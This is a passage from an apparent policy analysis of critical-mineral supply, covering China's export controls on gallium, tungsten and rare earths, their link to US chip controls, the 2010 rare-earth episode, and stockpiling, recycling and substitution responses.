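AI companies may also be less exposed to shortages than other buyers because they can pay more. The war with Iran cut off about a third of the world's helium in 2026, and spot prices more than doubled, yet TSMC, Infineon and other chipmakers reported no serious disruption. Petroni and Orru attribute this to long-term contracts, storage caverns that hold more than the industry uses in a year, and margins high enough to outbid nearly every other buyer. In a partial gallium shortage, makers of power converters for data centres could probably also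 outbid LED makers. Higher bids would not help if supply stopped completely and stocks ran out.

### A counterweight to chip controls

Khan's 2021 brief on chip controls already included a section on how China might respond and an appendix on American reliance on Chinese raw materials. China's mineral controls later gave it something to bargain with, as the November 2025 truce showed.

If chips lost value, the United States and China would have fewer reasons to compete over minerals. Washington might relax the controls that Beijing objects to, and Beijing would gain less by threatening mineral supplies to get chips. Three of the five measures in the table came after restrictions on chips or on the companies that buy them, but the other two came after tariffs. China might also have introduced some of the measures anyway. The military ban of December 2024 has stayed in place through the truce,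 which suggests that Beijing also wants to hold back American weapons production, whatever happens to chips.

Countries with no stake in the chip dispute restrict mineral exports too. The Democratic Republic of Congo has set a quota on cobalt exports, and Zimbabwe has restricted lithium exports.

More efficient AI could also strengthen China's bargaining position. If Chinese developers learn to do more with fewer chips, an offer to relax American chip controls is worth less to Beijing. China's leverage over minerals would hardly change, because carmakers, turbine makers and armies would still need the same magnets and cutting tools. To keep minerals flowing, Washington would have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs. Better algorithms could therefore make China more willing to use its mineral controls, even though it would have less reason to use them to get chip controls relaxed.

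### Lessons from 2010

China's first widely noticed apparent use of rare earths as leverage was unrelated to AI. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained its captain. Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stalled for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and some scholars doubt that it ordered one. At the time, China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths and was already reducing its export quotas. The prices of some elements rose more than tenfold by mid-2011.

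Buyers responded quickly. Japanese companies redesigned magnets and motors to use less dysprosium, and a state agency and the trading house Sojitz invested $250 million in the Australian producer Lynas. The American company Molycorp reopened the mine at Mountain Pass in California. Prices then collapsed, partly because buyers were using less and partly because supply had grown. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, but Lynas survived with Japanese support. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from around 90 per cent to around 60 per cent.

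The Japanese redesigns were an efficiency gain that helped to end the price shock by lowering demand for rare earths. But the lower demand also helped to bankrupt one of the few companies that could have prevented the next emergency. Fifteen years later, China still refined most of the world's rare earths and used them as leverage again.

### What buyers are doing now

Governments have since tried to keep new suppliers in business after prices fall. The American government lent $150 million for a plant at Mountain Pass to separate heavy rare earths, and has guaranteed the mine's owner a minimum price for some of its output. Such support is necessary because refineries outside the dominant country cost about 50 per cent more to run, according to the IEA. Rare-earth refining became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025, thanks to new projects in the United States and more output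 in Malaysia. But in 2035, planned refineries outside China could still process only two thirds of the rare earths mined outside China, and planned magnet factories only a third.

Tungsten has the most new supply. Kazakhstan's Boguty mine produced 2,400 tonnes in 2025, its first year, and South Korea's Sangdong mine resumed production in March 2026 after more than three decades, according to Industrial Info. The United States plans to bar Chinese tungsten from important defence uses starting in January 2027, so some buyers will have to pay for more expensive non-Chinese tungsten.

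Stockpiles can protect countries sooner than new refineries can. The IEA estimates that holding stocks of 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. The USGS estimates that losing gallium and germanium would cost the United States $3.4 billion, so preventing that loss alone would justify the stocks if China cut off both metals about once every four years. Fewer cutoffs could be enough, because the stocks would also cover nine other materials and protect many other countries. The European Union has shortlisted tungsten for its first joint stockpile.

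Recycling adds less to supply. Average recycling rates for the main energy minerals are about 10 per cent and could approach 20 per cent by 2040. The United States recovers gallium only from factory scrap, not from discarded products. Argus (2026) reported that the country restricted exports of tungsten scrap in August 2026 to keep more for its own processors.

Critical minerals have substitutes in some uses. Special glass can replace germanium in infrared lenses, and silicon competes with gallium in solar cells. But Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium chips in many defence applications, and most alternatives to tungsten in cutting tools only reduce the amount of tungsten needed.

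Lower demand for gallium from AI could make it slightly harder for new refineries to survive. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and these projects need customers who will pay more than the Chinese price. At American import prices for 2025, the 85 tonnes that data centres might need in 2030 would be worth about $50 million. Halving that demand would cut annual sales by about $25 million in a very small market.
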